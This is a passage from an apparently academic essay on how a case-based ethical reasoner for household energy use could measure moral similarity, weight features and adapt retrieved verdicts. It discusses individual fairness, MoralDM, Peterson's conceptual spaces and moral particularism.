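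The builder can handle the energy example by adding a derived feature, consumption divided by fair share, which is 1.2 in both cases. Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues note that features of this kind take more computation but can retrieve more relevant cases. To compute this one, the builder again has to know what a fair share is.

### Where the weights come from

The simplest approach is for the builder, or an expert the builder consults, to set the weights by hand. Hand-set weights are easy to inspect, so a resident who thinks the agent gives too little weight to cold homes can point to the number that should change. But the builder may have no better reason for choosing a weight of 4 than a weight of 2.

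The agent can also learn the weights from the verdicts already in its case base. For each candidate set of weights, it hides one case, predicts its verdict from the others, and repeats this for every case. It then keeps the weights that produce the fewest errors. This procedure is called leave-one-out cross-validation. Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2010), in *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity*, likewise propose estimating a similarity function from data when the aim is to predict how often something happens.

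This procedure can't choose weights from cases A and B alone, because whichever one the agent hides, it will predict the opposite verdict from the other, whatever the weights. A large case base would do better, but the weights would reproduce whatever pattern the old verdicts followed. If past judges had ignored cold homes, the fitted weight on temperature would be close to zero.

Wang, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on Learning Fairness Metrics for COMPAS Data*, tried to learn distances from people's ratings. Americans who said they had served on a jury rated how likely each of 200 criminal defendants was to commit another crime within two years. After quality checks, 20 raters remained. The team trained three learning methods on 140 of the defendants and tested them on the other 60, repeating this ten times with different splits.

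The learned distances were only slightly better than plain Euclidean distance at predicting a defendant's rating from the five nearest neighbours. They were clearly better at predicting which of two defendants had a rating closer to a third defendant's. In another test, on risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use, one learned distance got 29% to 38% of such comparisons wrong, against 31% to 40% for Euclidean distance. The biggest gain was 5 percentage points, and the results varied by about that much from run to run, though Wang and colleagues call the margin large.

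The raters also disagreed about whether to grant bail at a given level of risk. One would have granted it to 76.5% of the defendants they rated extremely likely to reoffend, while another would have granted it to none of the defendants they rated that way. So people who agree that two defendants pose similar risks may still disagree about bail. A distance function learned from risk ratings measures similarity in risk, and a builder would have to argue separately that this similarity is what matters for bail.

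### Asking people what is similar

A builder can also ask people about similarity directly. Much of this work starts from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who wanted to prevent discrimination by systems that classify people, for example to decide which credit card to advertise to them. Their principle, now called individual fairness, is that such a system should treat similar people similarly. They state it as a condition on a classifier M, which gives each person a probability for each outcome:

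D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here d is the distance between people x and y for the task, and D is the distance between their probabilities. If two applicants are 0.1 apart, their chances of seeing the better card may differ by at most 0.1.

An energy agent that scores actions from 0 (unethical) to 1 (ethical) could follow the same condition. With range-scaled distances, the new case is 0.225 from B, which scores 1, so its score must be at least 0.775. It is also 0.301 from A, which scores 0, so its score must be at most 0.301, and no score satisfies both limits. The stored cases already violate the condition, because their scores differ by 1 although they are only 0.338 apart. Either one of their scores is wrong or the distance between them is too small.

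If the builder multiplies every distance by 3, A and B are just over 1 apart and the conflict disappears, but the score for 600 Wh can then be anything from 0.325 to 0.904. The condition can expose an inconsistent case base and rule out some verdicts, but it usually leaves more than one possible. Dwork and colleagues note that many classifiers fit the same distance, and that one that treats everybody identically always fits.

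They also say that justifying the distance is one of the hardest parts of their framework. They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, and that it would be public and open to continual revision. That would suit an energy agent, because the households it serves could see and dispute the weight given to grid load. It leaves open how the regulator should choose that weight.

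Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, proposed approximating the distance from the answers of a human arbiter who knows the field and is free of explicit biases. The arbiter mostly makes comparisons and occasionally gives an actual distance. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, consider it difficult, if not impossible, for experts to judge how similar two people are. They ask only which people are equally deserving, and only for a small sample.

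*Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) relies entirely on questions of the form "is i more similar to j or to k?" Its model allows for mistakes by making answers more random as the distances from i to j and from i to k get closer. The algorithm uses the answers to estimate a Mahalanobis distance, which generalises the weighted Euclidean distance by adding weights for pairs of features. Such a distance could, for instance, let a rise in consumption partly offset a fall in grid load.

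In tests, classifiers trained to be fair under the estimated distance were almost equally fair under the true one, with differences below 1%. But the team generated the true distances at random and simulated the answers from them, so the tests show that the algorithm can recover a distance of this form if the answers are based on one. Whether people's judgments of moral similarity are based on such a distance is an open question. The simulation also used answers to about half of the 842,520 possible questions of this kind about 120 individuals, far more than a panel of residents would answer about their neighbours' heating.

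Even a perfectly estimated Mahalanobis distance is limited when cases involve energy, because it depends only on the differences between them. An extra 100 Wh adds the same amount to the distance whether the grid is idle or nearly full. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018), in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness*, expect that in many realistic settings the right distance will not be a simple function of the recorded features.

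For the energy agent, a comparison question might be "is consuming 600 Wh tonight more like case A or case B?" If the other weights are 1, an answer of "A" implies that the weight on load should be above 2.01. However, the resident may have first decided that consuming 600 Wh tonight would be wrong, then picked the case that looked wrong for the same reason. The answer would then already include the verdict that the agent was supposed to work out from the distance.

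Fleisher makes a related objection in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*. To judge whether two people are relevantly similar, someone must first decide which features are relevant to fairness, which is already a moral judgment. So similar treatment can't serve as a non-circular definition of fairness. Fleisher adds that the arbiters may make systematic mistakes, which collecting more answers won't average out.

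The circularity is less damaging for a case-based reasoner than for a definition. The builder needs similarity only to extend people's judgments to cases they haven't considered, not to explain what ethical energy use is. A few hundred moral judgments about which cases are alike could still be useful in thousands of new ones. But the bias would carry over too, and would be harder to notice in a table of weights than in a written rule. One possible check is to test rival distances with the public. *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025) describes an experiment in which each participant sees only the features that one similarity function uses and judges whether the risk levels given to a pair of defendants are fair.

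Gilboa and Schmeidler's theory suggests a way to find out what people treat as similar without mentioning similarity. The interviewer keeps the problems and acts in memory fixed, changes the results, and asks which act the person would now choose. For example, the interviewer might ask whether the person would take 600 Wh or 300 Wh tonight if the 500 Wh evening had gone badly and the 580 Wh evening well. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that if the answers satisfy five conditions, some similarity function accounts for all of them. In the 1997 version, the interviewer must already know how good each result is, but Gilboa, Schmeidler and Wakker (2002) derived those values from choices too.

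Amounts in watt-hours fit the 1997 theorem badly. The theorem requires that, for any four acts and any order of them, some history of results would lead the person to rank the acts in that order. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that this can fail for quantities, since someone may always rank selling 200 shares between selling 100 and selling 300. A person could easily always rank 600 Wh between 500 and 700 Wh too. The theorem also doesn't fully determine the similarities, because adding the same amounts to every act's similarities doesn't change which act comes out best. But it can move an act's total from above zero to below it. Choices between amounts could therefore show that a person prefers 500 Wh to 600 Wh without showing whether 600 Wh is ethical.

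### Matching relations instead of features

A feature distance can miss a difference that most people notice at once. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015) uses two scenarios from a psychological study. In both, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In the first, someone could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the second, someone could throw one guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest and save the nine. Participants generally accepted the first action and rejected the second.

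If a case records only the threat, the place, the number killed and the number saved, the distance between these scenarios is zero whatever the weights. They differ in how the events are connected. On the patio, the death is a side effect of saving the nine, while in the other scenario it is the means of saving them.

Structure mapping, a theory of analogy from psychology, compares cases by the relations between their parts. The Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on this theory, takes two cases written as logical statements about people, objects and events, and looks for the best way to pair their parts. It ranks pairings that preserve whole systems of relations, such as "the order causes the deaths", above pairings of isolated attributes. It then gives the match a similarity score and uses the old case to fill gaps in the new one. If the old case includes a decision, the program proposes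 the corresponding decision in the new case.

Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008), in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, built this engine into MoralDM, a program meant to reproduce people's moral decisions. In one of its scenarios, someone can divert a convoy of food to a second refugee camp, saving 1,000 people there while 100 die in the first. People tend to refuse. Psychologists explain this by "sacred values", such as human life, which people won't trade and which make them less sensitive to numbers. MoralDM solved the convoy scenario by analogy with one about moving road-safety money from an area where it saves 50 lives to another where it would save 200. The answer there was to leave the money where it was, so the program decided not to divert the convoy.

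MoralDM accepts an analogy only if the similarity score passes a threshold and the two cases agree on whether the values of their options are close or far apart. When a sacred value is at stake, the program loosens its criterion for "close". In the convoy case, it treats 900 (1,000 saved minus 100 dead) as close to −900. The published rule can't produce this result, because it requires the gap between two values to be no more than the larger of their absolute values, and here the gap is 1,800 and the larger absolute value is 900. It is therefore unclear how the program handled the numbers.

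MoralDM's explicit rules override its analogies when they disagree. The program matched the majority of human participants in all 8 scenarios of one test and in 11 of 12 in another. In the second test, the rules alone got 8 right and analogy alone got 11, so adding the rules to analogy did not improve the score. That score is also less impressive than it looks, because most or all of the 12 scenarios are probably among the dilemmas that Blass and Forbus left out of their later study. They excluded those dilemmas because the right answer was always to do nothing.

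A third experiment tested analogy alone with one to seven solved cases in memory. The share of correct answers rose steadily with more cases, but only because the program gave up less often; the answers it gave were no more reliable. The share of wrong answers went from 18% to 25%, but the change was not statistically significant.

Blass and Forbus made three changes. Their version first picks a few candidates by a quick count of shared content, instead of comparing a new case with every stored one in detail. It merges similar cases into generalisations, where details that few of the cases share, such as the bomb, lose their influence. It also rejects any analogy that implies something already known to be false in the new case. They tested it on eight scenarios in four pairs, each pair as easy to confuse as the two bomb cases.

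Matching against generalisations did as well as an exhaustive search of the cases. With five to seven cases in memory, it did better than the quick search over individual cases, and with seven it answered every scenario correctly. With the new check, the program could only give the right answer or none, which is a good property for an ethical reasoner. But eight scenarios about one moral distinction are a small test, and Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary.

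Before any matching began, the program also used explicit rules to work out whether the harm in each scenario was a means or a side effect, and each solved case included a statement of why its answer was right. With that information, a simple distance with a heavily weighted "harm is a means" feature would have separated the two bomb scenarios. Structure mapping is more flexible because the builder needn't choose a fixed list of features for all cases, but someone still has to make sure the record includes the morally important relation.

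Better matching also cannot correct a bad verdict in the case base. *Mitigating Adversarial Norm Training with Moral Axioms* (Olson and Forbus, 2022), from the same research group, addresses a version of this problem. Olson and Forbus trained a program on an "inverted world" in which hitting people was obligatory. Without built-in principles, the program misjudged all 34 moral test items. With five principles, such as a prohibition on harming others, it judged 28 correctly and still learned 74 of 75 harmless conventions. The 28 included all 27 items about prohibitions but only 1 of the 7 about obligations, such as helping an injured person. An energy agent that started with false verdicts might likewise learn from fixed principles not to cut off a neighbour's heating, but not how much energy to share.

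Researchers are still making structure mapping faster, as in *SMTB* (2026), so the time that detailed matching takes may matter less in future. Quantities are a harder problem for the energy agent. "The household consumes 500 Wh, which warms the flat" has the same structure as "the household consumes 600 Wh, which warms the flat", and the two amounts are of the same order of magnitude. The engine would match the cases closely and carry the verdict over unchanged. The extra 100 Wh could affect the match only if the record for the new case included a relation that the old one lacked, such as "the consumption exceeds the fair share" or "the consumption causes a neighbour to go short".

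## Whether moral similarity behaves like a distance

A distance function represents moral similarity as closeness in a space. The philosopher Martin Peterson defends this idea at length in *The Ethics of Technology* (2017). Peterson starts from Aristotle's advice to treat like cases alike and uses geometry to determine which cases are alike.

### Principles as regions

The geometry comes from Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces. *Can we Use Conceptual Spaces to Model Moral Principles?* (Verheyen and Peterson, 2020) explains the theory using birds. A child who knows a few typical birds and fish will class a penguin as a bird, because it is more like a crow than a typical fish. The concept "bird" is then the region of the space that is nearer to a typical bird than to a typical example of anything else.

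Peterson treats moral principles as regions too, with dilemmas about technology in place of animals. There are five principles, and each gives a condition that the use of a technology must meet to be morally right:

- Cost-benefit: its net benefit to everyone affected is greater than that of any alternative.
- Precaution: people take reasonable measures against threats that are uncertain but not negligible.
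- Sustainability: it does not significantly deplete natural, social or economic resources in the long term.
- Autonomy: it does not reduce the independence, self-governance or freedom of the people affected.
- Fairness: it does not lead to unfair inequalities among them.

To apply the method, the user first finds a settled paradigm case, of the kind casuists use, for each principle. Shea (2019), in a review of *The Ethics of Technology*, describes two ways to do this. The user can pick the most typical case or average the positions of several cases that the principle clearly covers. People then judge how similar the cases are to one another, and these judgments determine each case's position in the space. Finally, the user divides the space into a Voronoi tessellation, in which every point belongs to its nearest paradigm.

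Suppose the judgments produce a flat map with the cost-benefit paradigm at (2, 2), the fairness paradigm at (8, 2) and the precaution paradigm at (5, 9). A household's plan to consume 600 Wh on a winter evening is at (6, 3). The plan is 2.2 from the fairness paradigm, 4.1 from the cost-benefit paradigm and 6.1 from the precaution paradigm, so the fairness principle applies and the other two get no weight. If the plan were at (4.9, 3), just across the boundary, only the cost-benefit principle would apply.

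The energy agent uses distance to find the nearest case and copies its verdict, while Peterson's method takes only a principle from the nearest case and applies it to the new one. If consuming 500 Wh that evening is at (5.5, 3), it falls under fairness too. Under the fairness principle, 500 Wh can be acceptable and 600 Wh wrong if the household's fair share lies between them, even though the two plans are close together on the map.

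But the principle doesn't define a fair share. In another review of *The Ethics of Technology*, Shrader-Frechette (2017) complains that the principles depend on words such as "unfair", "reasonable" and "significant", which people can interpret in contradictory ways.

A principle can also have several paradigm cases. Verheyen and Peterson suggest drawing one map for each way of choosing a single paradigm per principle. With two paradigms for each of five principles, there are 2⁵ = 32 maps. If 600 Wh falls under fairness on 24 of them and under cost-benefit on 8, fairness applies to degree 0.75. Peterson holds that an action in such an overlap can be right to some degree and wrong to some degree, and that an agent may choose at random when principles conflict, provided each principle is given due weight. Shrader-Frechette asks why a clash between the fossil-fuel industry's costs and everyone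 else's claims should make it "somewhat wrong" to halt climate change. Random choice also has the same fault here as in the pill-sorting robot, since being unsure which principle applies is no reason to act on the wrong one some of the time.

### What students judged to be similar

Verheyen and Peterson tested whether people's judgments form such a space. They surveyed 475 students in an engineering ethics course at Texas A&M University and kept 392 after removing those who failed an attention check, did not understand the instructions or said they had not tried hard enough.

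The students read ten cases of 100 to 200 words, two for each principle. The researchers made sure the two cases for each principle had little in common on the surface. One autonomy case, for instance, was about internet censorship in China, and the other about a Texas law that took away cities' power to regulate fracking. The students rated the moral similarity of all 45 possible pairs on a seven-point scale, without being told which respects to consider. They also chose the principle that should apply to each case, or "none". Of the 392 students, 173 chose principles first and 219 rated similarity first, before they had seen the principles.

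The researchers averaged the ratings and used multidimensional scaling, which turns a table of dissimilarities into a map. A computer moves ten points around until the distances between them match the table as closely as possible, and the remaining mismatch is called stress. In two dimensions, the stress was 0.155 for the first group and 0.167 for the second. Random numbers give an average stress of 0.235, and the cut-off for a map worth interpreting is 0.174. In three dimensions, the stress was 0.088 for both groups, just under the cut-off of 0.092. That cut-off is low because ten points in three dimensions have 30 coordinates with which to fit 45 averages, so even random numbers fit fairly well.

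The five principles appeared as regions. In three dimensions, the two cases for each principle lay close together, and the map looked much the same whether or not the students had seen the principles beforehand. In two dimensions, the autonomy and fairness cases overlapped. The intended principle was also the most popular choice for every case, with support ranging from 46% for a case about the cost of carbon emissions to 86% for one about the Challenger space shuttle disaster.

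In any true distance, the direct route is never longer than a detour, so if A is 1 from B and B is 1 from C, then A is at most 2 from C. Moral similarity might well break this rule. Someone could find 500 Wh much like 600 Wh, and 600 Wh much like 700 Wh, but see a large moral difference between 500 and 700 Wh because only one is within the fair share. A good map doesn't show that the original ratings obeyed the rule, because Verheyen and Peterson used interval scaling, which can add the same amount to every dissimilarity before fitting. For example, no map could exactly reproduce dissimilarities of 1, 1 and 5, but adding 3 makes them 4, 4 and 8, which fit perfectly on a straight line.

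The map was also most accurate over short distances. When Verheyen and Peterson kept only one case per principle, most of the 32 possible sets of five cases failed a test of whether the ratings had more structure than randomly reshuffled ones. Such a test has little power with only ten pairs, but they also found that the full map fitted small dissimilarities better than large ones. They conclude that the structure came mainly from the closeness of each principle's two cases. This matters for Peterson's method because the borders between regions depend on the distances between paradigms of different principles. A case-based reasoner is less affected, since it only has to identify which cases are close.

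### Similar in what respect, and to whom

Before this experiment, Shrader-Frechette had objected that it makes no sense to ask how similar two cases are without saying in what respect. One person might compare them for fairness and another for the risk of catastrophe. They would then mean different things by "similar", and there would be little reason to average their answers. Lokhorst (2018), in *Martin Peterson*, also a review of the book, raises the same question by listing more than a hundred virtues, from acceptance to zeal, any of which someone might have in mind when comparing cases.

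Verheyen and Peterson reply that the averages were extremely stable, with a reliability of 0.99 out of a possible 1. This would be impossible if everyone had answered at random or by a purely private standard, so it does count against the claim that people's answers are unrelated.

But the figure says less about agreement than it seems to. The average correlation between two students' ratings was only 0.29 in one group and 0.23 in the other, so one student's ratings accounted for about 8% or 5% of the variation in another's. Averaging turns weak agreement into high reliability. If n people's ratings have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the reliability of their average as

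n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

For 173 students and a correlation of 0.29, this is 50.2 / 50.9, or 0.99. Any group of that size with the same slight tendency to agree would have produced a value this high.

An average can also be stable when raters use different concepts. Suppose half of all people compare two cases on fairness and rate their similarity 7, while the other half compare them on catastrophic risk and rate it 1. Large samples will average close to 4, though nobody thinks the cases are moderately similar.

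The researchers partly addressed this with a second method, individual differences scaling, which draws one shared map and gives each person weights that stretch or shrink its dimensions. Someone whose ratings were unrelated to the map would have weights close to zero, and they found no one like that. So the students may have used the same considerations but disagreed about how much each one mattered. Carelessness may also explain some of the low correlation, since students rated each pair only once and typically finished the survey in 26 minutes.

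A shared map is not enough for a builder, because two residents who share one can still get opposite verdicts from the same case base if they weight its dimensions differently. In the earlier example with cases A and B, consuming 600 Wh was ethical if grid load had a weight of 1 and unethical if it had a weight of 4. The builder can average the residents' weights, but that is a decision about whose morality the agent should follow, which the builder can't derive from scaling.

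A small panel might not produce a usable map. When Verheyen and Peterson drew random samples of 20 students, between 30% and 50% of the maps failed at least one of their two statistical tests. With 80 students, between 1% and 14% failed. A neighbourhood that wanted its own distance function would therefore need answers from a fairly large number of residents.

The choice of raters also matters. The class was 78% men, and 88% of its members were between 18 and 25. Shea reports that in one of Peterson's earlier studies, only 41% of professional philosophers applied the sustainability principle to a case about climate change that Peterson regards as its paradigm. Peterson suggests this is because many of them were Americans, who are generally sceptical about climate change. Shea doubts that this explains philosophers' answers, and they seem more likely to have thought that another principle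 was important too.

Shrader-Frechette blames the short case descriptions. The climate case quoted a report on rising emissions but did not mention that poorer countries cause the least warming and will suffer the most from it. If it had, more people might have chosen fairness. An energy agent's case records could have the same problem. If a record mentions a neighbour's shortage but not the household's sick child, raters will group it with other cases about sharing energy.

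Lokhorst also asks why there should be five principles, since four or six would divide the space equally well. To Lokhorst, the list looks like a set of topics currently in fashion in engineering ethics. The experiment can't settle this, because the researchers chose cases to represent the same five principles they then found. It is reassuring that students who had not yet seen the list produced the same map and chose "none" only 3% or 4% of the time. But a sixth principle was unlikely to show up without cases about it.

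### Stable judgments and correct ones

Even if a much larger survey removed all these doubts about the map, the map would still show only what people think. Verheyen and Peterson accept that nobody can derive what people ought to do from facts about their opinions alone. To get from the map to a verdict, they add the premise that people's judgments of similarity are, on average, reasonably accurate.

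Nothing in their data supports that premise, and they don't claim otherwise. Reliability shows that a second group of students would give the same answers, but two groups with the same prejudice would also agree. Surveying more people would not help, for the reason Fleisher gave about systematic mistakes. Shrader-Frechette finds Peterson inconsistent on this point. In the book, Peterson recommends comparing many people's judgments to make more accurate moral decisions, but elsewhere declines to say whether majority opinion is a good guide to the truth.

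Verheyen and Peterson mention a more modest use of the map that does not need the premise. It can show whether people are consistent by revealing cases they consider similar but treat differently. A builder could check a case base this way before trusting its verdicts, though the check would not show which of two conflicting verdicts was wrong.

There is also some evidence for the earlier worry that similarity judgments already include the moral judgments they are supposed to support. The researchers drew a second map using only the students' choices of principle, counting two cases as similar if a student chose the same principle for both. This map closely resembled the one drawn from similarity ratings. They say similarity judgments reflect the situation after a person has balanced the competing considerations. Such judgments are useful for recording what people concluded, but an agent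 facing a new case has only the considerations and must balance them itself.

### Features that change sides

A weighted distance is calculated from the recorded features of cases, and it assumes that a given difference in a feature counts the same in every case. The particularist philosopher Jonathan Dancy casts doubt on this assumption with holism about reasons, the view that a fact which is a reason for an action in one situation may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another.

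The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) illustrates holism with a funny remark. Its humour is usually a reason to make it, but if the remark is also offensive, the humour may be no reason at all, or sometimes even a reason to keep quiet. Holists say that an appreciative audience "enables" the humour to be a reason, offensiveness "defeats" it, and a gloomy mood that needs lifting "intensifies" it. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, gives the example of pleasure, which is often good but is bad when it comes from watching someone else suffer. The seller agent's formula adds up pleasure whatever its source, so it would count a bully's enjoyment in favour of bullying.

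Holism does not refute a fixed-weight distance outright, because a distance measures only how far apart two cases are, not whether a feature favours or opposes an action. A case base can therefore hold one case in which a feature favours an action and another in which the same feature counts against it. Problems arise when the agent meets a combination of features that is not in its case base.

*A dilemma for reasons additivity* (Keeling, 2021) discusses an example from the philosopher John Horty that shows the problem. Someone is deciding whether to go for a run. Heat alone or rain alone is a reason not to, but rain makes the heat easier to bear. Suppose the person should run if it is both hot and rainy, or neither, and otherwise should not.

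No additive score can capture this. Suppose each factor counts as +1 if it is present and −1 if it is absent, these values are multiplied by fixed weights h for heat and r for rain, and a total of zero or more means "run". A hot, dry day must score below zero, so h − r < 0. A cool, rainy day must too, so r − h < 0. Both cannot be true, because r − h is the negative of h − r.

If a reasoner that copies the nearest case has stored all four kinds of day, it does better than this, because it always finds an exact match. But suppose it has stored only three, and today is hot and rainy. If h and r are now the weights in its distance function, and a difference in either factor counts as 1, the squared distances are as follows.

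| Stored case | Verdict | Squared distance from a hot, rainy day |
|---|---|---|
| Hot and dry | don't run | r |
| Cool and rainy | don't run | h |
| Cool and dry | run | h + r |

The only case with the right verdict is the furthest away, whatever positive weights the builder chooses. The same happens if any of the other three days is missing instead. With fixed weights, the agent can store a case in which a feature has come to favour the opposite verdict, but it can't predict that change.

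An energy agent could easily meet this pattern. With a frail person at home, running the heater is right on a freezing night and wrong in a heatwave, and the verdicts for leaving it off are reversed. An agent that knew any three of these four verdicts would get the fourth wrong. The drivers in New York and London who keep to the wrong side of the road fit the same pattern.

### What a single pair of cases can show

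A feature can also count in the same direction in two cases but matter more in one of them. *The additive fallacy* (Kagan, 1988) examines a common way of arguing that ignores this possibility. The philosopher James Rachels, for example, compared two men who each set out to drown a young cousin in the bath. Smith drowns the boy. Jones finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and does nothing. Rachels invites the reader to agree that Jones behaves as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

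According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (2002), Kagan replied that Rachels's conclusion follows only if a factor that matters in one case must make a difference in every pair of cases that differ only in that factor. This assumes that an action's moral status is a sum to which each factor contributes separately. Kagan objected that someone could describe a pair of cases in which killing does seem far worse than letting die, and use the same reasoning to "prove" the opposite of Rachels's conclusion. He also objected that nobody had explained why the factors should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication.

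Even the verdict on Rachels's pair is open to dispute. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Frances Kamm's claim that it would be permissible to kill Smith, but not Jones, if this would bring the child back to life.

Kagan's argument undermines the evidence a builder would use to set a weight. If 500 Wh and 600 Wh were both ethical at noon in July, the builder might infer that energy should have a weight near zero, but the same reasoning would require a large weight if only 500 Wh were ethical on a January evening.

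With fixed weights, the builder has to choose one retrieval threshold for all situations, and it will be wrong in some of them. Suppose an extra 300 Wh makes no moral difference at noon, but an extra 50 Wh does in the evening. A threshold that accepts a gap of 300 Wh at noon will also accept a gap of 50 Wh in the evening, and the agent may copy a wrong verdict. If the builder instead set the threshold for the evening and applied it all day, the agent would reject many good precedents at noon. It would then need roughly ten cases for each situation, instead of two, to cover every amount from 0 to 1,000 Wh.

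Kagan's question about multiplication suggests why the two times of day differ. The harm from extra consumption may be roughly the extra energy used multiplied by how scarce supply is. Supply is not scarce at noon, so the product is zero however much energy the household uses.

### Defaults, finer features and local weights

Holists have a reply to the worry that their view leaves nothing general to learn from. Dancy suggests that some facts are reasons by default. If pain is bad in a situation, that needs no further explanation, but if it isn't bad, that does. *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* (Cullity, 2018) defends the more moderate view that some considerations count for an action in one situation and against it in another, while others never switch. For a distance function, this would mean keeping the fixed weights as a starting point and adding conditions that change them. For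 example, energy use might have a high weight unless the neighbourhood has surplus energy.

*Turning on Default Reasons* argues that most ways of distinguishing default reasons from others are either implausible or too weak for particularists' purposes. This matters less to someone building an agent than to a philosopher, because a default weight can be useful without reflecting anything deep about morality. The builder cares more about whether the list of exceptions is finite, which holism leaves open. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism notes that even if reasons depend on context, a finite number of enablers and defeaters might operate in regular ways, in which case someone could in principle write them down.

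Some particularists go further and deny that any finite formula leads from the reasons in a situation to the right verdict. Selim Berker argues that they then cannot explain what it means for a fact to count in favour of an action. If these particularists are right, case-based systems would have to get some cases wrong, just as systems with fixed weights would, because a finite case base with any computable distance function is itself a finite formula. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that case-based methods come closest to implementing particularism in a machine.

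Another reply is that a feature only seems to change its importance because the builder has described it too coarsely. Schwarz imagines someone who thinks they value only being rich and being famous, and then notices that the two values don't add up. Schwarz advises looking for a more specific description of what the person cares about, which might include not being both. In the running example, the builder could add a feature for whether the weather is uncomfortable, which is true of hot, dry days and cool, rainy ones. If this feature has a larger weight than either heat or rain, the nearest case to a hot, rainy day is the cool, dry one, and the agent gets the right answer. Similarly, "energy taken from neighbours who are short" could have the same weight at noon and in the evening.

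In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) proves that almost any evaluation of whole situations has an additive counterpart. Even a view inspired by Kant, on which happiness makes things better if the person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious, can be expressed as a sum if one divides the situation into parts that don't overlap.

This preserves additivity but leaves it with nearly no content. If suitable parts exist for almost any set of verdicts, the builder learns very little about which features to record from the claim that fixed weights would work with the right ones. In the extreme, each situation could become a feature of its own, and the agent would match every stored case perfectly but learn nothing about the next one. Philosophers have raised a similar worry about the view that the "whole" reason for an action includes all the enabling and defeating facts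 around it, since a reason that large may seldom occur twice. Finer features help only if they recur, and the builder had to know how heat and rain combine before defining "uncomfortable".

The builder could instead keep the features simple and let the weights vary by region, so that energy matters little when supplies are ample and a lot when they are short. Individual differences scaling similarly varies weights between people, but each person's weights still apply across the whole map. Weights that vary by region solve the problem of the 300 Wh and the 50 Wh because each region gets its own cut-off. However, someone has to set the boundaries between regions, and an agent that learns the weights from past verdicts has fewer cases to learn from in each region. If the weights depend on the new case, the distance may also depend on the direction of comparison. For example, a January evening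 could be far from a July noon when the evening is the new case, but close when the noon is.

Regional weights do not help when a feature counts for an action in some cases and against it in others. On the hot, rainy day, the cool, dry case is the furthest away whatever positive weights the agent gives heat and rain, even if it learned them only from such days. A Mahalanobis distance, which adds a weight for each pair of features, can bring those two cases together, but the same weight pushes the hot, dry case and the cool, rainy case apart. For the agent to decide correctly about the heater in an unfamiliar combination of weather and need, the builder has to supply either a feature that already combines them, such as whether the flat is too cold, or a rule for when to reverse the retrieved verdict.

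## Carrying a verdict over to a different case

A rule for changing a retrieved verdict is a piece of adaptation knowledge, which researchers have long regarded as the hardest part of a case-based reasoner to build. In *Opportunistic Adaptation Knowledge Discovery*, Badra, Cordier and Lieber (2009) call adaptation the "Achilles' heel" of case-based reasoning because it needs domain knowledge that is difficult to acquire. In *Robust Adaptation, Machine Learning Driven Adaptation, and Their Implications in Case-Based Reasoning*, Ye calls it arguably the most difficult of the method's four steps. McDonnell (2006) reported in *A Knowledge-Light Approach to Regression using Case-Based Reasoning* that most working systems retrieved old solutions without trying to adapt them.

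Cases are appealing partly because nobody has to work out each solution from first principles. But Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues point out that adapting a solution often means reasoning about how each difference between the problems should affect it, and that preparing a system to do this can take a lot of work. *Enhancing Academic Advisement with Case-Based Reasoning* (2026) lists four kinds of knowledge in a case-based system: the cases, the features that index them, the similarity criteria and the adaptation knowledge. Once the system is running, it accumulates cases, but the other three kinds of knowledge usually stay the same.

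d'Aquin, Badra and colleagues, in *Case Base Mining for Adaptation Knowledge Acquisition*, divide adaptation into three steps. The system lists the differences between the old problem and the new one, uses its adaptation knowledge to turn them into a difference between the solutions, and then changes the old solution accordingly. For an ethical reasoner, the problem is a proposed action in a situation, and the solution is the verdict. If the new action consumes 100 Wh more on an otherwise identical evening, the agent might infer that the verdict should be 0.1 lower and change a score of 0.7 to 0.6. Finding the 100 Wh and subtracting the 0.1 are easy. To connect them, the agent has to know what 100 Wh is worth morally, which is what Chaput and colleagues asked.

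### Copying the verdict

Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues consider copying the old solution appropriate for many classification tasks, because each class appears often in the case base and a sufficiently similar case probably has the right solution. An ethical reasoner with only two labels will have plenty of cases of each. But whether the nearest case has the right label depends on how close the stored cases lie, on both sides, to the point where the verdict changes.

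For example, on a certain kind of evening, any amount up to 550 Wh might be ethical and any amount above it unethical. If the agent has stored 500 Wh as ethical and 700 Wh as unethical, it copies the wrong label for every amount from 551 to 599 Wh. Adding a case that labels 600 Wh unethical removes all of these errors. Leake, Ye and Crandall, in *Supporting Case-Based Reasoning with Neural Networks*, make the general point that a larger case base can reduce the need for adaptation knowledge. But the energy agent would need closely spaced cases for every kind of evening, and a person would have to judge each one.

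### Writing the rules by hand

Early systems used rules that their designers wrote. CHEF, a cooking program that Lopez de Mantaras and colleagues describe, could turn a recipe for beef and broccoli into one for chicken and snow peas by swapping the ingredients and then adding a step for skinning the chicken.

Adaptation rules that work well separately can cause problems when combined. Smyth and Keane's *Experiments on Adaptation-Guided Retrieval in Case-Based Design* describes Déjà Vu, a system that designs control programs for vehicles carrying coils of steel around a mill. Its "specialists" each make one change to an old program, such as switching a vehicle from one speed to two. But a faster vehicle uses more power and may run out before it arrives, so the system also has ten "strategies" for detecting and repairing such side effects.

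The energy agent might have one rule that raises the score for heating a sick person's room and another that lowers it for using more energy. If the extra heating cuts the power to a neighbour's medical equipment, the sum of the two adjustments could be badly wrong, because moral factors don't always combine by addition, as Kagan argued.

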